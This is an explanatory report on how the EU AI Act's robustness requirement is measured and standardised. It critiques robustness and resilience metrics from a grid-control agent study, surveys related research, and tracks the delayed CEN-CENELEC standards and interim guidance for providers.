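### Robustness: how well the agent withstood bad data

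Let R(k) be the agent's reward in step k with correct readings and R′(k) its reward with altered ones. Similarly, a(k) and a′(k) are the actions it chooses. The main robustness metrics are:

| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Reward lost | Σ R(k) − Σ R′(k) |
| Decisions changed | number of steps in which a′(k) ≠ a(k) |
| Steps survived | number of steps before the grid fails |
| Reward per action | total reward ÷ number of steps in which the agent acts |

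The number of decisions changed tests stability and the number of steps survived tests reachability, both of which are properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2. Reward per action shows whether the agent needs more interventions, which often cost money, to get the same result. Tjhay and colleagues also score how similar each changed action is to the original, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

| Result | Random faults, 20% | Random faults, 100% | Gradient-based attack | Learned attacker |
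|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and survival, compared with correct data | above 90% | not both above 90% | above 90% | below 30% |
| Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of changed actions | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |

The gradient-based attack changed about one decision every two days, and the learned attacker changed about 15 a day. Reward per action was well below normal under random faults, so the agent had to intervene more often for the same reward. Reward per action was more than 20% above normal under the gradient-based attack.

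The number of changed decisions is a poor measure of the damage. Which decisions change, and when, seems to matter more. The learned attacker changed only about 1.6 times as many decisions as the most frequent random faults did, but the grid failed far sooner. A provider could truthfully report that the agent kept to about 95% of its decisions under the learned attacker, even though the grid survived for less than 30% of its usual time.

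The similarity score is no better as a measure of harm. Actions under random faults were less similar to the originals than actions under the learned attacker, but the random faults did less damage. The formula also divides by the number of changes each action makes to the grid, so it is undefined when the agent does nothing. Tjhay and colleagues do not explain how they scored these cases. If they scored them as zero, the low scores under random faults may mostly mean that the agent acted when it would otherwise have waited. This would fit its low reward per action.

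The good result under the gradient-based attack is weak evidence of robustness. The attack could alter every reading in every step, but it changed fewer decisions than random faults did at the 20% setting, where only about one fault was active at a time. The 10% limit, which doesn't apply to random faults, may explain part of this, but the attack may also have been badly tuned.

Tjhay and colleagues also looked for weak spots by calculating how often the agent's decision changed when a given reading was significantly altered. Under the gradient-based attack, this rate was highest for the line flows and the demand at one substation. This could help a provider decide where to install a second sensor. But decisions changed only 1.7 times per 1,000 steps, so the finding is based on fewer than 500 changed decisions across all 35 episodes.

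### Resilience: how well it recovered

One resilience metric is the area between an agent's reward curve without altered readings, R(k), and its curve with them, R′(k). This area is approximately the sum of the differences R(k) − R′(k) from the start of the disturbance. If the disturbed agent falls behind by 0, 4, 8, 4 and 0 points in five successive steps, the area is 16.

Calculating this area is almost the same as calculating reward lost, which Tjhay and colleagues count as a robustness metric, so the area does not measure recovery separately.

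Gains can also cancel losses. If the agent in the example later does better than the undisturbed one by 4, 8 and 4 points, its area returns to zero. This could well have affected the results, because on average the disturbed agent was behind by 8 to 11 points at its worst and ahead by 6 to 9 at its best. *RESMETRIC* (2025), a tool for calculating resilience metrics, includes a similar area, which becomes negative if a system performs better after a dip than before it. Reporting losses and gains separately would avoid the problem.

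Two other metrics measure time:

time to the lowest point = t_min − t_start

time to recover = t_max − t_min

Here t_start is when the disturbance begins, t_min is when the reward is lowest, and t_max is when it is highest after that. In one example under the gradient-based attack, the reward fell for about 190 steps, or 16 hours, and then recovered over about 110 steps, or 9 hours. That is much faster than the average drop under the same attack, which took 943 steps in total:

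| Average result | Random faults (range of five settings) | Gradient-based attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the lowest point | 431–480 | 476 | 424 |
| Steps to recover | 393–527 | 467 | 518 |
| Drops per 1,000 steps | 0.64–0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Area per 1,000 steps | 47–146 | 10 | 109 |

Tjhay and colleagues write that the gradient-based attack caused longer degradation and recovery than random faults, but their figures show this for only two of the five random settings. The attack's times are slightly above the average of the five random settings, by 20 steps for degradation and 24 for recovery.

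Such small differences may be due to chance. The paper gives averages without any measure of spread. More random faults should do more harm, but as the chance of a new fault rises from 20% to 100% in equal steps, the area goes from 47 to 146, 55, 111 and 78. This suggests that 35 episodes were too few.

The definition of recovery also causes problems, because recovery ends at the highest later reward, whether or not that is a normal level. If an agent's reward fell from 50 to 20 and then rose to 30, the agent would have a recovery time even though it had regained only a third of its loss. An agent that was back to normal within an hour could also get a recovery time of several days, because its reward peaked later for an unrelated reason.

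The results also use a different unit from the formulas, which add up the reward for each episode and count how many episodes pass, while the results count steps. 110 steps take about 9 hours, but 110 full episodes would take more than eight years. Tjhay and colleagues do not give the formulas they used for steps. Counting episodes makes sense for an agent that is still learning from one episode to the next, and they note that their metrics can also be used in training, but the agent they tested was already trained.

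Such formulas would need a rule for when a drop begins and ends, because one episode can contain several drops. Multiplying the number of drops by their average length suggests that the agent's performance was declining or recovering about 58% of the time under the gradient-based attack, and 64% to 76% of the time under random faults. But the agent kept more than 90% of its reward in most of these tests, so many of the "drops" may have been ordinary fluctuations.

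Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, warn that resilience metrics depend on the analyst when people mark the stages of a disruption by hand. They trained machine-learning models on simulated failures in wireless networks to mark the stages instead. With the best models, the overall resilience metrics were off by less than 1% on the networks and by about 2% to 10% on a simulated airport, which the models had not seen in training. Automating this step makes the measurements easier to reproduce. However, each simulation contained one clear disruption, which is easier to mark than a month of fluctuating rewards.

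### Comparing the state of the grid

Tjhay and colleagues also measured recovery by comparing the grid's state under the disturbed agent with its state under the undisturbed one. They used cosine similarity, which treats the two states as lists of numbers and equals 1 if the numbers are in the same proportions. In one example with the learned attacker, the similarity dropped sharply and returned to 1 after about 20 steps. After a later, smaller drop, it took about 200 steps to recover.

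The table of averages contains a mistake. It gives values of up to 3.78 for the extremes of the cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1. The rows are still labelled as differences in reward. The values may be percentages, in which case the similarity typically fell by 3 to 4 points and recovered to within about 1 point of normal. This is a guess, but it would fit the areas in the same table.

The other figures in this table follow a clearer pattern than those for reward. As random faults become more frequent, the area rises steadily from 7.6 to 13.5 per 1,000 steps, and the number of drops rises from 1.0 to 1.8. The gradient-based attack does cause longer degradation and recovery here than any of the random settings. Under the learned attacker, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps (3.7 days) to recover, more than twice as long as in any other test.

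However, similarity to the undisturbed grid does not guarantee safety. If the flow on every line doubled, the cosine similarity of the flows would still be 1, although many lines could be dangerously overloaded. A grid can also be very different from the undisturbed one and equally safe if the agent has found another good solution.

### Blackouts and the missing pass mark

The learned attacker caused the grid to fail early, yet the agent coped rather well with it when judged only by the reward-based resilience metrics. Under this attacker, the agent had the fewest drops and reached its lowest point soonest, and its area was smaller than under random faults at the 40% and 80% settings.

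The likely explanation is that the measurement stops when the grid fails. Tjhay and colleagues do not mention this, but their figures imply it. At the 40% setting, the agent lost less than 10% of its reward and the area was 146. Under the learned attacker, the agent lost more than 70% of its reward, but the area was only 109. If the area included the reward lost after a blackout, it should have been at least seven times as large as at the 40% setting.

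Leaving blackouts out of the average recovery time can make a fragile system look resilient. Suppose the grid blacks out within an hour in nine out of ten tests and takes 30 minutes to recover in the tenth. The average would be 30 minutes, because only the tenth test is counted. A better metric would be the share of tests in which the grid returned to an acceptable level within, say, two hours. Here it would be 10%, because a blackout would count as a failure to recover.

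The study sets no pass mark for any of its metrics. At the 20% setting for random faults, the grid survived about 95% as long as it did with correct data. If it normally survives all 28 days, this could mean that every episode ended about 34 hours early, or that one or two of the 35 ended almost immediately and the rest were unaffected. An operator would want to know which, and might consider even one additional blackout unacceptable.

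Tjhay and colleagues leave two tasks for future work: agreeing on thresholds with decision-makers and determining whether a system can be certified as safe to operate. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026), a conference paper from the power-industry association CIGRE, proposes criteria for moving an AI system from requirements to offline development and then to supervised operation. These criteria could include minimum results on robustness and recovery.

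### Follow-up work from AI4REALNET

The online record of the paper by Tjhay and colleagues lists only the original version from April 2025. As of May 2026, the publication list on the project's CORDIS page, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, contained no correction and no later paper on robustness or resilience.

AI4REALNET has continued the approach in its evaluation protocol, which has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. According to CORDIS, the project uses separate perturbation agents for the electricity, railway and air-traffic simulations, and measures resilience by recovery after a perturbation. The progress report presents this as a complement to the Act's concept of robustness. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns to produce the results.

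Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project has also released AINETUS, an open-source assistant for grid operators. Slides by AI4REALNET (2026) show that AINETUS combines Grid2Op with AI agents and an operator interface. Researchers could use it to repeat the tests with a dispatcher who can reject bad recommendations.

In a 2026 competition based on the project, participants control a simulated grid with 118 buses for a week while lines fail without warning, so the disturbances affect the grid itself and not just the readings. The score combines operating costs, including the cost of a blackout, with the use of renewable energy, but has no separate measure of recovery.

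*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the top five entries, which kept the grid running in 189 of 208 final tests. The controller chooses actions using optimisation and short simulations, without a learned decision rule. It also exploits a competition rule under which the simulator cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines the attack could target there is already disconnected. The controller deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region.

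In the team's own 764 tests, the controller faced 62 attacks with this trick and 2,378 without it. It completed 706 tests with the trick and 679 without, so it could handle most attacks even without the trick. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the lower number of attacks shows reduced exposure rather than an ability to withstand attacks. A real attacker could choose another line and exploit the missing backup.

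The same rule can penalise recovery. A simple controller that only reconnected lines completed 92 tests, compared with 152 for one that did nothing. Reconnecting a line exposed its region to attack again, and the simple controller faced almost three times as many attacks. Its lower score is partly due to how the simulator chooses its attacks, so the score alone does not show that restoring lines is harmful.

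### Other ways to measure recovery in AI systems

In the study by Tjhay and colleagues, the gradient-based attack could interfere at every step, even while the agent was "recovering". Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate robustness and resilience more clearly. They measure robustness as the total reward while a disturbance continues. To measure resilience, they start a new episode from the state the disturbance caused and let the agents continue without further interference. Both measures count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

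The study covers teams of agents that control robot hands, drones, traffic lights and the voltage in a power grid. Its 82,620 experiments consist of 3,060 training runs, each evaluated 27 times: once under normal conditions, and once for robustness and once for resilience under each of 13 kinds of disturbance. Under severe disturbances, robustness and resilience were only weakly correlated, so neither was a good predictor of the other.

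Li and colleagues also found agents that had one property without the other. Some performed reliably under constant noise but could not recover from an unusual starting state, often because they had rarely encountered such states in training. Others recovered well from many starting states but failed when noise continued, because small errors kept misleading them. A provider that tests only robustness would miss an agent's inability to recover, which could matter when a grid controller restarts after a partial blackout.

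In the resilience test, each group of agents starts from the state it reached during the disturbance, so a more robust group may start from a less disrupted state. Starting all groups from the same set of disturbed states would isolate their ability to recover. Total reward also does not show how long recovery takes, so an operator would need to measure that separately.

Recovery time can include the time needed to notice the problem. For systems of several agents built on language models, *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) proposes a mean time to recovery that covers both detecting that the system's reasoning has drifted and restoring coherent operation. The paper tests this measure on simulated drift.

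*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) also measures the effort of recovery, in an evaluation of ten methods for controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks. Its "recovery cost" covers the additional planning, movement and risk from when a robot departs from its normal course until its performance is acceptable again. Two methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share of tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high.

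The method with the lowest recovery cost, ReAct, completed only 38.5% of its tasks. As with the grid, recovery figures need to be read together with the share of tests in which the system succeeded.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* also found that improving one aspect of resilience could worsen another. One change raised the robots' task completion score under heavy stress from 0.833 to 0.917 but increased their recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. Another change, meant to make recovery easier, reduced the recovery cost by 43% but lowered the completion score from 0.887 to 0.819. That trade-off might be worth it for a household robot, but a grid operator would probably accept the extra recovery effort if it prevented a blackout.

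## Why does the Act give no numbers or test methods, and what have the standards added?

EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve and leave the measurements and tests to technical standards. The AI Act does the same, but most of its standards are late. As of December 2026, the only one with legal effect covers quality management. Work on a separate robustness standard formally began in August 2026, and no draft has appeared.

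### How the EU divides the work between laws and standards

The EU has written product laws this way since 1985, under its "New Approach". The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that the law contains only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical details.

For example, EU law requires toys for small children to have no parts that a child could swallow or inhale. A European standard turns this into a test, in which a part is too small if it fits entirely into a cylinder 31.7 mm wide. Any manufacturer can run this test with a cheap plastic tube.

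The Commission formally requested standards for the AI Act from CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and the national bodies then comment and vote on each one in a stage called the enquiry. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks whether it meets the Act's requirements and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity.

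This presumption relieves a provider of having to show for itself that its system's level of robustness is appropriate. An authority that disagrees has to explain why following the standard was not enough. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, so a provider may show compliance in another way.

The Commission has limited control over the content of the standards. When it replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, but they could not vote and did not take part in the drafting. The Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference, but it cannot rewrite the technical provisions. The European Parliament and member states can object after publication. A committee of experts will probably set any limit on how many suitable applicants a CV sorter may wrongly reject.

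### What paragraph 2 leaves open

Article 15 doesn't specify which perturbations a system must withstand or how much performance it may lose. Paragraph 2 only requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and sets no deadline. As *Lost in Vagueness* points out, the Act also doesn't explain what an appropriate benchmark is or who should create and maintain one.

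The paragraph names accuracy and robustness, but not cybersecurity or resilience. It also mentions "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include the time a grid controller needs to recover from a fault. But if "resilient" in Article 15 means resistant, as seems likely, the drafters had little reason to ask for a separate measure of recovery.

There is no public sign that the Commission's encouragement has produced an official benchmark for accuracy or robustness, but researchers have built their own. RobustBench compares how well models withstand adversarial examples, and WILDS tests them under distribution shift. These benchmarks can show that one model is more robust than another on the same task, but not how robust a diagnostic system has to be before a hospital may use it.

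### Why one number would not fit every system

Suppose Article 15 allowed accuracy to fall by at most five percentage points when a system receives poor inputs. Sorter A, one of the two CV sorters compared earlier, would meet this limit on bad scans if accuracy meant the share of correct decisions, but not if it meant recall. A five-point loss in a grid controller's accuracy might be harmless or cause a blackout, depending on which decisions go wrong.

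A workable limit would need a metric, a set of perturbations and a threshold for each use, and Article 15 covers uses as different as surgery and school admissions. The legislature would have had to write hundreds of pages of annexes for systems, many of which did not yet exist.

Methods also change faster than laws. The runner-up in the 2026 verification competition took two months to build. The EU took almost eight months to adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, even though it treated that law as urgent. A test written into the Act in 2024 could easily have been out of date before Article 15 applied.

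The EU does put numbers into some product laws. The Euro 6 rules, for example, limit a new diesel car to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Such a limit is possible because the law concerns one kind of product and one measurable quantity, and regulators have agreed on how to test it. Robustness has no agreed test even for a single use such as sorting CVs. The variety of AI systems is therefore a good reason to keep numbers out of Article 15, but it doesn't justify leaving them out everywhere. If the standards don't contain any either, each provider has to choose its own.

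### Robustness of what, and to what?

That is the main worry in *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, November 2025), which splits robustness into two questions to make it testable.

"Robustness of what" is the performance that has to stay stable. The provider chooses a metric that reflects the system's purpose, measures it under normal conditions and decides how far it may fall. "Robustness to what" is the set of perturbations under which that performance has to stay stable. A developer of self-driving cars has to consider adversarial attacks, while an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus may not.

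According to Tamponi and colleagues, the answers depend on the use case, the data and the model. A system that reads CT scans has to work with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Images and text need different tests because images can be blurred, while text can contain typing mistakes or unusual phrasing. The model's design also matters. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, can make a model more accurate but also more vulnerable to attack.

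They illustrate this with two published studies of AI systems that detect disease in medical images. Both systems are convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue under a microscope | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | The same hospital and a US collection |
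| Perturbation | Six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths | The change from Chinese to US patients |
| Measure | AUROC before and after, and the share of attacks that succeed | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

The two robustness tests have almost nothing in common apart from this metric. A general instruction to "test robustness" would have allowed either test for either system, even though a good result against adversarial attacks is little evidence of how well a model will perform on patients from another country.

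The comparison is weaker evidence that the two systems *need* different tests, because each research group tested what it was interested in. The kidney cancer model will also receive images from laboratories with other scanners and stains, and somebody could tamper with a chest X-ray. Under Article 15, the provider of either system would have to consider both kinds of problem.

Even a standard written for a single domain may be too broad. Both systems in these cases classify medical images, so a standard for medical image classifiers would cover both but could still leave the provider to choose among 18 combinations of attack and strength. To be useful, the standard would have to be specific to particular tasks.

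### The proposed alternative

Tamponi and colleagues find existing robustness standards too generic to settle such choices. When they wrote, the only one adopted at European level was ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. It is a technical report, and its adoption in Europe did not bring a presumption of conformity, although they call it a harmonised standard at one point. They warn that vague standards would leave too much to providers' interpretation and could lead to superficial compliance.

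They propose several layers of standards. General standards would define shared terms and principles. Below these, standards for particular domains would list the relevant perturbations, explain their causes and suggest remedies. A provider would work through the list during development and narrow it according to the system's use case, data and model.

The last layer is a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, which the standardisation organisations would maintain. Providers could report their experience and propose new methods. They could also use the repository to find suitable regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Tamponi and colleagues hope it would keep guidance current between the slow official updates of the standards.

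The repository would help keep test methods up to date, but following them could not give providers a presumption of conformity. The Commission has to check a fixed text before it publishes the reference, and it could not do this for a list that changes every month. Tamponi and colleagues accept that providers' contributions would only be informative. Someone would also have to screen the proposals, since companies have a reason to recommend tests that their own products pass.

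A more basic obstacle to the domain standards is a shortage of experts. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated notice on an EU-funded site for standards experts, said the drafters of the general standard were "urgently looking for experts" to help write it. If JTC 21 struggled to staff one document on accuracy and robustness, it could hardly write separate ones for hiring, credit, education and border control at the same time.

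### Few general standards or many specific ones?

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, took nearly the opposite position in its 2024 report *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Centre wanted a few general requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific provisions only when strictly necessary. It also wanted the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for providers to select suitable tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

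They prefer the wording of the Commission's formal request, M/593. In it, the Commission asks for standards on risks common to AI systems in general, which may, and where relevant should, include specifications for particular domains and uses. The standards must contain concrete, verifiable requirements and testing procedures. Where they cannot cover every purpose, they should at least offer a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them.

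The two positions may be easier to reconcile than this suggests, because a general standard can prescribe how a provider must choose and justify a threshold without prescribing the threshold itself. It could, for example, require every provider to list foreseeable perturbations, test each at several strengths, report the worst result and explain why it is acceptable. An auditor could check these steps for both a CV sorter and an X-ray system.

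The drawback is that two providers could follow the same procedure and reach very different levels of robustness, yet both would benefit from the presumption of conformity. Whether that is acceptable depends on how strictly the standard limits a provider's choice of acceptance criteria. If a provider only had to "define acceptance criteria", it could pick whatever level its system had already reached. The rule would be much harder to abuse if the provider had to set the criteria before testing and base them on the harm that errors cause.

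More specific standards may come from a provision that the European Parliament and Council added to Article 40(2) in July 2026. It requires the Commission to request standards for complying jointly with the Act and the product laws in Annex I. This could lead to a standard for AI in medical devices that covers both sets of rules. But it will not help with systems that are high-risk only under Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit. Under Recital 21, the joint standards are also expected to build on the general ones, so they may have to wait until those are finished.

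### How the standards missed their deadline

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was adopted, they accepted the European Commission's request for standards, which were due by 30 April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the drafts. Later that year, the Commission replaced the request with an amended version that matched the final Act.

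CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline for every standard. In October 2025, they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of their announcement. One measure lets them skip the separate final vote if the vote at the enquiry stage is positive. At the time, they aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

The number of unfinished documents has since grown. Tamponi and colleagues counted 15 published JTC 21 documents and 25 in progress in November 2025. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on a Luxembourg government website, gives 18 published and 35 in progress for July 2026. Many of these documents do not concern Article 15. One published standard, for example, covers the competences of AI ethicists.

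The first standard to support the Act was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, July 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline. The Commission published the standard's reference on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

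EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system that includes testing procedures. The standard therefore has some bearing on robustness. But a provider can have well-documented testing procedures and still have a fragile CV sorter, and following EN 18286 brings no presumption that the sorter meets Article 15.

### What happened to the robustness standard

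The robustness standard belongs to the series prEN 18229, *AI trustworthiness framework* ("pr" marks a draft). The series has changed its numbering, so older and newer documents use the same number for different subjects.

Accuracy and robustness were originally Part 2. An earlier project record for the *AI trustworthiness framework*, kept by DIN, the German standards body, describes a document that "covers Accuracy and robustness". According to ISS, the Serbian standards body, a comment period on this part closed on 6 January 2026.

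By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency. Portail Qualité lists three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on accuracy or robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* also titles Part 2 "Transparency". DIN still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft due in January 2027, but the abstract concerns transparency, so the draft probably will too. The Spanish agency AESIA still tells providers in its guide to look out for Part 2 as the standard on accuracy and robustness.

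DIN's Part 4 now covers accuracy and its Part 5 covers robustness. Both projects began on 4 August 2026. The record for the robustness part, prEN 18229-5, has no abstract or draft. StandICT.eu has published a scope for the accuracy part, which covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and is not specific to any sector. If the robustness part takes the same approach, it will be the kind of general standard that Tamponi and colleagues criticise.

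Even after the split, the drafters may be reusing text from the old Part 2. The split fits the Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness as separate items. Longterm Wiki's copy of a Commission page lists ten areas in all, including cybersecurity. None is resilience, so a standard on recovery would have to come from a broad reading of one of the ten.

The quality management standard took about a year from the start of its enquiry to the publication of its reference. At that speed, the robustness standard would have to enter enquiry around the end of 2026 for its reference to appear before 2 December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems. The standard seems unlikely to enter enquiry by then, because the project began in August and has no published draft. Makers of products under Annex I have eight months longer.

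For some manufacturers, the delay could also mean an additional inspection. Certain product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. Under Article 43(3), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the maker of a high-risk AI product may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications that cover everything in Articles 8 to 15. No manufacturer can meet that condition without a standard or specification for robustness. The delay affects the provider of a CV sorter less, because it may assess its own system in any case.

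### The draft on cybersecurity

Standards work on attacks has advanced further than work on accidents. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, has been at enquiry since 7 May 2026, more than eight months after that stage was due. Its listing gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. It is still a draft and brings no presumption of conformity.

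The draft turns paragraph 5 of Article 15 into a sequence of tasks. A provider first determines the conditions its system will operate in and the parts an attacker might target. It then identifies the system's vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decides which risks matter, and selects measures. The draft has separate provisions for each item on paragraph 5's list, from data poisoning to model flaws.

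Another chapter covers testing. For adversarial examples, the provider has to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and state its assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions can change the result considerably. An attacker with a copy of a diagnostic model can calculate which pixels to change, while one who sees only the diagnoses has to find them by trial and error.

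The scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, which is closer to a pass mark than anything in the Act. But the clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with several others, so it can hardly contain thresholds for every kind of system. It more likely explains how providers should set their own.

The draft also acknowledges that some techniques are more mature for some systems than for others. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible, because no verifier can currently prove much about a large language model. But a provider could also declare an expensive test unattainable, so the effect of this flexibility will depend heavily on how closely authorities examine the justifications.

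The draft supports two readings of Article 15 discussed earlier. It defines the cybersecurity of AI systems as protection against "malicious third parties", which fits the division between accidents and attacks better than the broader definition in the Cybersecurity Act. It also covers organisational as well as technical solutions, although paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. However, its annex of recommended organisational controls is not binding.

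### The next part of ISO/IEC 24029

ISO and IEC are preparing a third part of their series on the robustness of neural networks, after the overview and the part on formal methods. Tamponi and colleagues called it promising and expected it to cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift. The draft of Part 3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, has a narrower scope. It provides a methodology for using statistical methods to assess robustness.

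Such a methodology could still help the provider of an X-ray system decide how many images to test and how confident to be in the result. It would not determine which perturbations matter in a hospital or how many missed tumours are too many. It also applies only to neural networks, so a lender that scores applicants with decision trees would need a different methodology.

An international standard has no special status under the AI Act unless CEN and CENELEC adopt it as a European standard in response to the Commission's request and the Commission then publishes its reference.

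| Document | Subject | State in late 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Reference published in October | Yes, but not for Article 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, at enquiry since May | No |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August | No |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August, no published scope | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical tests of neural networks | Draft | No |

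### What the Commission could publish itself

Article 96(1)(a) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended these guidelines to the duties of deployers but set no deadline. There is no public sign that the Commission has issued guidelines on Article 15 since then.

The Commission does have deadlines for two related documents. By 1 August 2027 it must explain how companies can combine the Act's requirements with those of other product laws. By 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance and a voluntary template for plans to monitor systems after release. The template could help companies detect distribution shift, but it is due only three months before Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems.

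Guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law, but they do not bind the courts or bring a presumption of conformity. Article 41 also allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" if the standardisation organisations miss their deadline or deliver inadequate standards. Following these specifications would bring a presumption of conformity, and a provider that did not follow them would have to justify that its own solution was equivalent.

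Common specifications are therefore the quickest way for the Commission to set numbers itself. But like the legislature, it would need different thresholds for different uses. It would also have to do the technical work that JTC 21 has not finished, probably with far fewer experts. A specification for one well-understood use might be realistic, but one for robustness in general would probably be no more precise than the standard it replaced.

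### The Cyber Resilience Act route

Before 2026, the option of meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act appeared only in that law. The European Parliament and Council copied it into a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it easier to find, and stated in recital 19 that this should not change how the two laws interact.

Under Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the product must meet that law's essential cybersecurity requirements, and the manufacturer must have suitable processes for handling vulnerabilities. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product, must also demonstrate that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

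This last condition limits how much work the route saves. The maker of a grid controller can use one assessment and one set of documents for both laws, but it still has to show that its model can withstand data poisoning and adversarial examples, which requires the same tests as for everyone else. The Cyber Resilience Act sets no thresholds for these tests either, because it also states essential requirements and leaves the details to standards.

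Some high-risk systems cannot use the route. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a direct or indirect connection to a device or network, but it excludes medical devices, so the provider of an X-ray system needs another route. A CV sorter that customers install on their own computers would normally be covered, but one they use only through a website might not be, because the law covers remote services mainly when they are part of a product.

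The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems. The gap matters little in practice, but a provider that launches a system during it should not rely on this route alone.

### Who decides on the numbers?

Choosing a threshold is partly a technical question and partly a question of what people should have to put up with. An engineer can measure what share of suitable applicants a CV sorter rejects because of bad scans, but whether 2% or 10% is acceptable is a value judgment, and the employer, the software company and the applicants may well disagree about it.

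Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI standards are made. It argued that a few large companies dominate the process and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents.

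The complaint relied partly on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group argued that the openness rules for other EU law should therefore apply to these standards too. The European Commission replied that it monitors the work and takes responsibility for checking the results, but leaves the drafting and technical content to the standardisation organisations. Commission officials had also told the group that they held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

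On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding, so the Commission could decline.

There is a good case for publishing the experts' affiliations for robustness in particular. If the standard lets each provider choose its own threshold, people affected by these systems have an interest in knowing whether the experts who wrote that rule work for providers. Work on the robustness part has only just begun, so the Commission could still make changes before the important choices are made. Publishing affiliations would not make the standards more precise, however, and it could delay them if companies became reluctant to send experts.

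## What can a provider do now to test and document robustness and resilience?

Article 15 may apply before the robustness standard is ready, so until then providers have to choose their own tests and limits. A guide by AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, offers a procedure for this, with metrics and examples. But it sets no pass marks and has little on how to measure recovery, so providers have to add both.

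### A guide from the Spanish sandbox

The robustness guide is one of 16 developed from Spain's AI sandbox. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), twelve high-risk systems from six sectors went through simulated conformity assessments in the sandbox, covering robustness and error rates as well as paperwork. The robustness guide uses illustrative examples rather than results from those systems.

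The guides are not binding, but they may have some influence outside Spain. AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* describes them as a basis for the Commission's working group on European guides. So far, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk.

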